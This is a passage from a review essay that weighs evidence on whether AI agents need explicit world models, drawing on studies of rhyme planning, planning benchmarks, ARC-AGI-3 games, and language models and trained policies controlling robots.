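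The same is true of Leela's network and, through Stockfish, of Ruoss and colleagues' transformer. In all three cases, an explicit model helped produce a policy that works without one. The evidence therefore refutes the claim that an agent needs such a model when it acts, but not the weaker claim that a model is very useful for learning to act well.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Language models learn mostly from text by people who planned what they wrote, and some models seem to plan too. In 2025, Anthropic examined how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". The model's second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers expected it to write without much forethought and look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

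"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that when a model wrote a rhyming couplet, internal features standing for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. Suppressing these features made the model write a different line ending in "habit". Inserting the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems made the model end its line with the matching word in 70% of cases. It usually built a sentence in which the word made sense, rather than just swapping the last word.

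Other models rely much less on a rhyme planned at the line break. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the larger ones, a probe could predict the coming rhyme from the vector at the line break. But when Ma and Rui replaced this vector with one from a poem with a different rhyme, only Gemma-3-27B regularly switched to the new rhyme, in 63% of cases at the most effective layer. The replacement had little effect on the other models. Changing the vector for the last word of the first line did affect their rhymes, which shows that they kept using that word instead of a plan stored at the line break.

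Smaller studies also have mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports signs of rhyme planning at the line break in Gemma2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) finds that the larger models it examined begin the second line with little planning and activate rhyming features only near its end.

Models that look back at the rhyme word use the loophole in Hu and colleagues' theorem about belief states. Next-token training can produce a plan, as it did in Claude, but not reliably. Choosing a rhyme is also a modest kind of planning, because nothing in the world responds to the model's words before it finishes the line.

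### Searching in text

Reasoning models can search without a separate search program. In the small graph, such a model could write "5 comes from 8, 8 comes from 3, 3 comes from 7" and then give the answer. Each statement takes one look-up. In a harder problem, the model can write out one option, detect that it fails and try another. The text records which options it has rejected.

This answers LeCun's objection that a pure language model does not search, though the search differs from MuZero's. A tree search follows a fixed rule for choosing the next branch and keeps exact counts. A reasoning model's own output determines what it explores, and it may overlook a good option or abandon it because of a mistake. The same network also proposes the options, predicts what would follow and judges the result, so an error in what it has learned about the world may affect all three.

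Reinforcement learning can teach a model to search in this way even when its training text contains few examples, which is common because people usually publish the finished route or proof without the failed attempts. Suppose a model faces graphs with five arms. If it answers at once, it earns the reward about 20% of the time. If it occasionally traces the path backwards first, those answers earn the reward nearly every time, so training makes backward tracing more common. Nobody has to label the steps or tell the model which way to go. Reinforcement learning also avoids the problem with teacher forcing, because the model continues from its own text rather than from a supplied correct answer.

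Reinforcement learning can only reinforce a method that the model sometimes tries, so a model that never tried tracing backwards would go on guessing. Nagarajan asks whether reinforcement learning can teach skills that a model doesn't already have in some form, and what happens when rewards are very rare. Pretraining on varied text makes a lucky first attempt more likely, so the success of reasoning models probably depends on both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

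In their experiment with written reasoning, Xu and colleagues showed the model correct backward traces rather than using reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore establishes that writing the steps down makes the task easy, but not how readily a model would discover them from rewards alone.

### Language models that supply the explicit model

Finding a path through a graph requires no prediction when the prompt lists where each link leads, but an agent in an unfamiliar setting has to predict the results of its actions. A language model can provide those predictions to an ordinary search program. The program queries the model for possible actions and the state that would follow from each, and builds a tree from the outputs. Reasoning then becomes planning, with the language model used as a world model that describes states in text. The search is systematic, but the language model's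 mistakes become part of the tree.

For games and other tasks with clear rules, the language model can instead write the rules as a program that takes a position and a move and returns the next position. A tree search can call this program thousands of times without running the language model again. One can also test the program against recorded games before using it, and if it rejects a legal move, the language model can use the error to correct the code. Unlike a neural world model, a correct program does not drift during long rollouts, but a wrong rule will give the same wrong result every time. The method is also hard to apply to objects such as a crumpled shirt, because nobody knows how to write a short program that predicts how one behaves.

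This arrangement uses an explicit model with explicit states, as proponents of the thesis recommend, but an autoregressive language model wrote that model. Núñez-Molina and colleagues had earlier taken a step in the same direction by extracting planning rules from transformers trained on action sequences. Both results suggest that even where an explicit model is needed, this is not a reason to avoid training on observations.

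Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, trained language models specifically to be world models for software agents. The two models, the larger with 397 billion parameters, cover seven kinds of environment, including computer terminals, web search, software engineering and Android phones. Each receives a description of the environment, everything that has happened so far and the agent's latest action. It then predicts the text that the environment would return:

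ôₜ₊₁ = f(c, o₀, a₀, …, oₜ, aₜ)

where c is the description. If the description says that a computer has only 2 gigabytes of free disk space, for example, the model should predict that installing a large package will download normally and then fail. The team calls this next-state prediction, but what the model predicts is an observation, and it has no separate latent state.

The models were trained on more than 10 million recorded interactions. They first learned to predict what the environments returned, then to reason before predicting. Reinforcement learning then improved their predictions. On a test the team built from real interactions, they made better predictions than existing leading models.

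The team used the world model in two ways. First, it simulated environments for other agents to practise in. Agents trained in simulations of about 4,000 environments improved on two tests of general computer assistance. The team could also make the simulated tasks harder, for instance by returning only part of a search result so that the agent had to keep looking. With these adjustments, agents improved more than they did by practising only in real environments. Second, the team trained a model to predict environments before training it to act in them. This improved its performance on seven agent tests, including software repair and web research.

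The gains support LeCun's view that learning to predict the consequences of actions makes an agent better at acting. They don't support his choice to predict latent states, since Qwen-AgentWorld learned to predict only observations. They also don't show that an agent should query a world model before every action, because in the first use the agent practised in the model, as Dreamer's does, and in the second the agent itself had learned to predict.

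The Qwen-AgentWorld team argues that an agent that can predict the response to an action can in principle do at least as well as one that can't. This is true if the agent knows when to trust its predictions, but a planner that acts on a confident mistake can do worse than a policy that makes no predictions. Software is a favourable case for prediction because its output is already largely text. Even for phones and desktop computers, Qwen-AgentWorld uses written descriptions of the screen, so it doesn't have to predict pixels.

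## Direct comparisons of sequence-model agents and state-based agents

Few experiments train a sequence model and a state-based agent on the same data and test them on the same task. FLUX, a game designed to illustrate the thesis, compares an agent trained on the game with language models that had not practised it, so it is weak evidence about whether predicting observations or modelling states works better. Newer tests show that autoregressive systems can plan well in unfamiliar games, but most don't include a state-based agent for comparison. The closest to a fair test comes from work on robot policies. Learning to predict the future often improves these policies' control, whether they predict images or learned features.

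### The FLUX experiment

Alaswad and colleagues invented FLUX so that no language model could have met it in training. The board is a row of numbers that starts as [2, 1, 3, 1, 2]. Two players take turns, and on each turn a player either doubles one number or halves it, rounding down. A number that reaches zero disappears, so halving a 1 removes it. The players have different aims:

- The Shrinker wins at once if only one number remains.
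- The Amplifier wins at once if the sum rises above 20, whoever made the move.
- If neither has happened by move 15, the Shrinker wins if fewer than three numbers remain. Otherwise the Amplifier wins.

A language model translated the written rules into a simulator. The researchers then trained an agent there with tabular Q-learning for 30,000 games, some against random opponents and some against itself. The agent kept one table for each role, and each table eventually covered roughly 3,000 positions.

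The agent then played 100 games per role against each of GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The language models received the rules at the start and the current board at every turn.

| Language model | Its role | Language model won | Trained agent won | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Shrinker | 8% | 83% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | Amplifier | 14% | 76% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Shrinker | 6% | 80% | 14% |
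| DeepSeek-R1 | Amplifier | 10% | 78% | 12% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Shrinker | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Amplifier | 16% | 79% | 5% |
| All | Both | 11.3% | 79.0% | 9.7% |

The last column is puzzling because the three percentages in every row add up to 100, as if an invalid answer had ended the game. According to the paper, the model only lost its turn and a random legal move was played instead, so the game should have gone on to produce a winner.

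The language models played badly. As Amplifiers against the trained Shrinker, they won 10% to 16% of their games, while random play won 10.5%. As Shrinkers, they did better than random play, which won 1.2%. Alaswad and colleagues report that the models doubled large numbers when the sum was already close to 20, chose numbers that were no longer in the row, and overlooked losses two turns ahead.

### What FLUX can and cannot prove

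The difference between observations and states can't explain the result, because the thesis is about hidden states and FLUX has none. The row and the move number make up the complete state, and the language models saw the row at every turn. If the Q-learning agent had labelled its table entries with written descriptions of the board instead of lists of numbers, it would have learned exactly the same values, because each board has one description.

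The trained agent also had no world model during play. It only looked up a value for each move, although Alaswad and colleagues credit its success to look-ahead. It had practised in the simulator, as it could have on a real board. Only the language model that wrote the simulator turned observations into an explicit transition rule.

Nor was the agent especially strong. As the Shrinker, it lost all 1,000 games to a simple heuristic that considered one move at a time and preferred a higher sum and a longer row. The position [2, 12, 2], with the Shrinker to move, shows how little planning the Amplifier may need. If the Shrinker goes first, this position can arise after four moves: the Shrinker removes both 1s while the Amplifier doubles the 3 twice. Play then continues as follows:

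1. The Shrinker has to halve the 12. After any other move that keeps the sum at 20 or below, the Amplifier doubles the 12 and wins.
2. The row is now [2, 6, 2]. The Amplifier doubles the 6, which restores [2, 12, 2].
3. The players repeat this exchange until move 15. On that move the Shrinker no longer has to fear a reply, but halving a 2 only turns it into a 1. Three numbers remain, so the Amplifier wins.

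The rule "double the middle number" is enough to win from here. This makes the language models' results as Amplifiers look worse, since they won at most 16% of games in that role, while a one-step heuristic won every game against the same opponent. But it also makes the experiment a poor test of long-term planning.

Several control conditions would have made the comparison more informative:

| Missing condition | What it would help to separate |
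|---|---|
| A language model that practises for thousands of games and learns from the results | The effect of practice from the effect of the type of model |
| A sequence model and a latent-state model, both trained on the same recorded games | The effect of the training objective from the effect of the data |
| A language model that can run the simulator | Poor knowledge of the rules from poor use of them |
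| An untrained agent that searches the simulator | The value of an explicit model from the value of practice |
| A version of FLUX with part of the row hidden | The ability to track a state from the ability to choose a move |

There are fewer than 22,000 possible rows of up to five numbers with a sum of at most 20, so a program could easily search them all and work out the best move in every position at every stage of the game.

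Without these controls, the experiment shows only that an agent with 30,000 games of practice can beat three language models that had no practice. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 from January 2025, so their scores are also a poor guide to how current models would perform.

### Planning problems and chess

Classical planning benchmarks give the solver a written set of rules, a starting state and a goal, and a program checks the plan. Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced PlanBench, the best-known such benchmark for language models, in 2022. Its main tasks involve stacking blocks. One version disguises these tasks by replacing the names of the actions and facts with unrelated words, so a model cannot rely on training text about blocks.

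Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati tested OpenAI's o1-preview on PlanBench in 2024. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. Among earlier language models, the best had solved 62.6% of the ordinary problems, and none had reached 5% on the disguised ones. These models wrote their plans without help from a planning program. A conventional planner, which searches with an exact model of the rules, solves all of these problems at a tiny fraction of the cost.

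In 2025, Augusto Corrêa, André Pereira and Jendrik Seipp ran a harder test, giving the same 360 problems to language models and to LAMA, a strong conventional planner. GPT-5 solved 205 and LAMA 204. GPT-5 solved fewer when the researchers disguised the names in the problems, a change that doesn't affect a planner that uses only the structure of the rules. A language model could therefore match LAMA's explicit search on problems of this size, though part of its ability still depended on meaningful words.

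Chess gives less useful evidence because language models are trained on so much text about it. In August 2025, Google's Kaggle platform held a tournament for general language models, which had to play without a chess engine. OpenAI's o3 won the final 4–0. It had earlier beaten Kimi K2, which lost all four games because it repeatedly failed to give a legal move. Both models are autoregressive, so autoregression alone cannot explain Kimi K2's illegal moves. The tournament did not compare the models with state-based programs such as Leela, which are far stronger.

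### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, infer the goal and then reach it, preferably in few actions. Discovering the transition rule is therefore part of the task, unlike in FLUX, which provides the rules.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes three ways of running the model. In the standard set-up, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote. Another set-up kept the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed it when it became long. In separate runs, the model could write and execute code.

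| Set-up | Use of code | Explicit model of the game | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes only | No | Rules and states in the model's own shorthand | 62.7% |
| Earlier reasoning preserved | No | None supplied; the reasoning is hidden | 99.9% |
| Code sandbox | Yes | Programs that the model wrote for each game | Not reported with the other two |

With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The comparison included only members of the public who had completed the level. The result is strong evidence against the claim that an autoregressive system cannot learn how an unfamiliar environment responds to its actions.

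One way the model kept track of the games was by writing notes such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which gives the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and the direction the player is facing. Other notes record rules and planned sequences of actions. Writing the state explicitly as text in this way makes it easier for a transformer to follow a long series of changes.

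But the same model seemed much less capable when it had to condense its history into notes. At the "high" reasoning setting, it scored 54.8% with notes only and 99.9% with its earlier reasoning preserved. Some of the notes may have left out facts that the model needed later. The model may also have had to repeat earlier work, since the runs with preserved reasoning used about half as many tokens on games that both set-ups solved.

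When the model could run code, it wrote board parsers, game simulators and search programs. In a maze with guards, it wrote separate solvers for navigation, combat and moving patrols, and another program to check its predictions against its observations. These runs therefore used an explicit world model in the strict sense, but a language model built it during the game, much like the code world models that language models write for board games.

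The games have deterministic rules and clear goals, and they wait for the player to move. They have no irrelevant detail like the fluttering leaves in a camera image, so they do not test whether predicting observations wastes capacity on such detail. ARC Prize also did not run a state-based agent with the same amount of experience. Such an agent might still learn the games with less computation, as the thesis claims.

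### Autoregressive systems and next-token training

GPT-6 Astra is autoregressive, so its success refutes the claim that no autoregressive system can plan well. But OpenAI also trained it by reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from its final score what next-token training achieves alone. Pretraining may have given the model knowledge of how games and programs work, and reinforcement learning may have taught it to explore, check its ideas and keep useful notes.

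The PlanBench results suggest that reinforcement learning after pretraining matters a great deal for planning, since OpenAI had used it to train o1-preview to reason. But o1-preview differed from the other models in other ways too. To separate the effects of the two training stages, researchers would have to measure one pretrained network's planning before and after reinforcement learning, with the same unfamiliar problems and the same limit on written reasoning.

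The pretrained network might fail even if it has a world model, because a network that continues text may imitate a mediocre player when it has the knowledge to play well. Training it on a few examples of good play, or asking it only to predict the results of moves, would help to distinguish this case from a missing world model.

Dreamer and MuZero also learn from reward, so the role of reinforcement learning in these successes isn't evidence for latent-state models either. Comparing Dreamer or MuZero with a language model trained only on next-token prediction would be unfair, as was the comparison in FLUX between a Q-learning agent and untrained language models.

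### Robot policies with and without prediction

Comparisons in robotics are better controlled, because researchers can add or remove prediction of the future while keeping most of a policy the same. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) distinguishes two families of models. A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a network trained on images and text and learns to output robot actions. A world-action model (WAM) starts from a network that generates video and learns to predict future observations together with actions.

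Comparing finished systems from the two families gives no clear winner. *Faster-WAM* (2026) collects success rates on LIBERO-Plus, a simulated test that changes the camera position, lighting, objects and instructions. Among systems trained earlier on robot data, the VLA π₀.₅ reached 85.7%, the VLA π₀ 53.6% and the WAM LingBot-VA 69.5%. The two VLAs are further apart than either is from the WAM. In *OpenWAM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out that existing WAMs combine so many design choices that it is unclear which ones matter. In their own experiments, earlier training on recordings of people and robots improved a WAM's performance mainly in unfamiliar scenes.

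Finished systems also differ in their data, size and starting network, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of prediction. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) kept two policy architectures fixed and changed only the additional training loss. One loss trained the network to generate future images, and another trained it to predict a frozen encoder's features of future images. A control version predicted features of the current image instead.

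| Training loss | FastWAM, LIBERO | FastWAM, LIBERO-Plus | ImageWAM, LIBERO | ImageWAM, LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 95.3% | 45.6% | 90.2% | 61.4% |
| Actions and generated future images | 97.0% | 55.3% | 92.9% | 65.3% |
| Actions and features of the current image | 95.8% | 44.6% | 94.6% | 69.7% |
| Actions and features of future images | 97.5% | 55.6% | 96.8% | 80.0% |

Training models to predict future features or generate future images worked better than training them on actions alone, especially in the altered scenes of LIBERO-Plus. Feature prediction was about as good as image generation for FastWAM and much better for ImageWAM. This is some of the best evidence for latent prediction, because the architecture, data and training budget were the same.

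However, it doesn't show that the features must leave out visual detail. FastWAM scored highest on LIBERO-Plus, at 64.5%, when it predicted codes from a compressor trained to reconstruct images. Even a frozen encoder with random weights provided useful targets, giving 58.6%. On RoboTwin, a set of 50 tasks for two-armed robots, the feature-predicting version of FastWAM scored 91.4% and the image-generating version 91.2%.

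The starting network mattered less than one might expect from the debate between the two families. With feature prediction, a policy built on the vision-language model Qwen3.5-2B scored 81.1% on LIBERO-Plus, slightly above the 80.0% of the best policy built on an image generator.

An extra loss might also improve a policy simply by giving it more to learn from each recording. *What Should Robot Policies Learn to Predict?* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore kept the total number of training samples fixed. Each sample trained the policy either to output the demonstrated actions or to predict visual features eight steps later, given those actions. Splitting the samples equally between the two tasks raised success on LIBERO from 96.5% to between 97.3% and 98.2%, depending on the encoder that supplied the features.

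On CALVIN, where a robot receives five instructions in a row, the policy trained only on actions completed 4.31 of them on average. Splitting the training samples between actions and a second prediction target raised this to 4.45 when the target was features from V-JEPA 2, which learned by latent prediction, but lowered it to 4.24 when the target was codes from a compressor trained to reconstruct images. On LIBERO, the compressor's codes gave the best result. Giving only a quarter of the samples to actions improved results further on CALVIN with V-JEPA 2 but worsened them on LIBERO. The best target and the best split of samples therefore depend on the task.

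Generating video can have a larger effect. *DeVA* (2026) reports success rates on simulated RoboCasa tasks of 19.8% when the policy predicted only actions, 25.8% when it also predicted an image of the goal, and 36.8% when it predicted future video. Better connecting the video and action networks then raised success to 66.0%, so the design of that connection mattered more than predicting video.

*Beyond Task Success* (2026) found that WAMs often moved the target object closer to its goal and disturbed other objects less than VLAs did. But the study compared existing models, so it can't show that prediction caused the difference.

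Yu and colleagues' policies discard the part that predicts the future after training, and Shen and colleagues' policies also receive no predicted future when they act. In both cases, prediction helps by shaping what the policy learns from the current image, not by letting the robot compare imagined outcomes. A world model can also help at decision time, as when Alrasheed and colleagues used one to choose among a policy's proposed actions. Success with one of these uses does not show that a robot needs the other.

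### General language models in control of robots

General language models mostly did poorly at controlling robots in the first half of 2026, as would be expected if autoregressive models were unable to control physical systems. In *Claude plays robotics*, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several models control of simulated robots at different levels of detail. When the models had to direct a robot arm one movement at a time, none completed more than 5.5% of the tasks. No model could make a humanoid robot stand up from the floor.

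The models were also too slow. The legged robots needed about 83 commands a second, and the models could produce fewer than one, so the researchers paused the simulation while a model was deciding. The models did better when they wrote a program to control the joints, because the program could react on its own. When the models gave instructions to a trained VLA, the pair did worse overall than the VLA alone, although the strongest models helped on tasks that the VLA could not manage by itself.

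By November, the best models were much more capable. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a test with a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten tasks, a model practised in five scenes and could keep only the notes and code it had written. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

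GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 test episodes, compared with 43 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 41 for GPT-6.2 Sol. It never failed at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. Every model could walk the robot to a goal. But the models together put only five dishes in the rack in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, and none got any laundry into a washing machine.

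The pattern fits LeCun's view that physical interaction is harder for these models than symbolic tasks, although loading a dishwasher is also hard for reasons unrelated to prediction, such as contact between the hand and the dish. The test did not include a robot policy trained on the same five practice scenes, so it cannot show whether a latent-state model would have done better. The models also worked through code, so the result is evidence about a language model with tools, and the code may have handled much of the moment-to-moment control.

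新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulated contest in which four language models beat specialised robot policies at following instructions and understanding space. All four did worse than a specialised policy called Paimon at general manipulation, such as opening doors and pouring. GPT-6 Astra put a block into a box in all four layouts when it could see its history, but in only two when it could not. In the two failures, it picked up the block and then repeated the same unsuccessful movement. Four layouts are too few to give a reliable success rate, but one would expect this failure from an agent that cannot tell what it has already tried.

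*Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a small test by a data company that compared acting from images with more explicit methods. GPT-6 Astra, acting from camera images, selected the right object with a real two-armed robot 90% of the time, while a conventional control program did so 30% of the time. When the model had to choose among prepared movements using written descriptions, it succeeded only 25% of the time on an easier version of the task. An explicit description of a scene is therefore no advantage if it omits information the robot needs or if the available movements are too coarse.

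Results with real robots are improving quickly from a low level. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2% of trials across 16 two-armed tasks, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. The newer model also tied a knot in a rope and unfolded a T-shirt, which no model had done before in that test.

Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many robot benchmarks into one ranking, in which two language models now rank above every dedicated robot policy. They control robots by writing code, and among 21 language models, those that scored higher on coding tests usually controlled robots better. However, on the hardest tasks in one real-robot benchmark, the leading language model fully completed only one in ten, and each success took about 30 minutes and cost about $115.

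GPT-6.2 Astra controls robots much better than its coding scores would predict. Playground suspects that developers have begun to fine-tune their models for robot control, though public results cannot confirm this. If they have, the ranking is strong evidence that an autoregressive model can learn to control robots, but weak evidence that it could have learned this from text alone.
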